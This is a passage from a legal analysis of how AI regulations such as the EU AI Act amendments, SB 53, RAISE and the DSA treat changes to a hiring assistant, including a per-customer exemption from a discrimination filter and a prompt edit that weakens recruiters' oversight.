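| SB 53 and RAISE | Whatever the framework promises | Whatever the framework promises | Whatever the framework promises |
| Digital Services Act, if the chatbot is part of a very large platform | New assessment only if the edit counts as a critical function | Nothing | Probably nothing |

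Under an FDA-style plan with the limits suggested for the hiring filter, the threshold edit would need new approval. The exemption would too, unless the plan listed it. The prompt line could go ahead if it passed the plan's tests.

The company has to test the prompt edit before it can classify it. The new line might, for example, cut the hiring assistant's explanation of each ranking from a paragraph to a sentence. A recruiter may then no longer be able to tell when a ranking is wrong, and the Act requires human oversight.

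The exemption is disputed because "system" can mean the product as a whole or the version that one customer uses. Suppose the hiring assistant has 1,000 customers of equal size, and the company switches off the discrimination filter for one of them. The share of discriminatory assessments that get through rises from 5% to 100% for that customer, but only to about 5.1% across the whole product, which hardly affects the product's compliance. The amendments' recitals refer to "individual units" of the same type and model, and Article 25 transfers responsibility for a "specific AI system", so there is some support for judging each customer's version separately. That reading also protects the people the rule is for, since the filters at the other 999 employers don't help a candidate rejected by the one without a filter.
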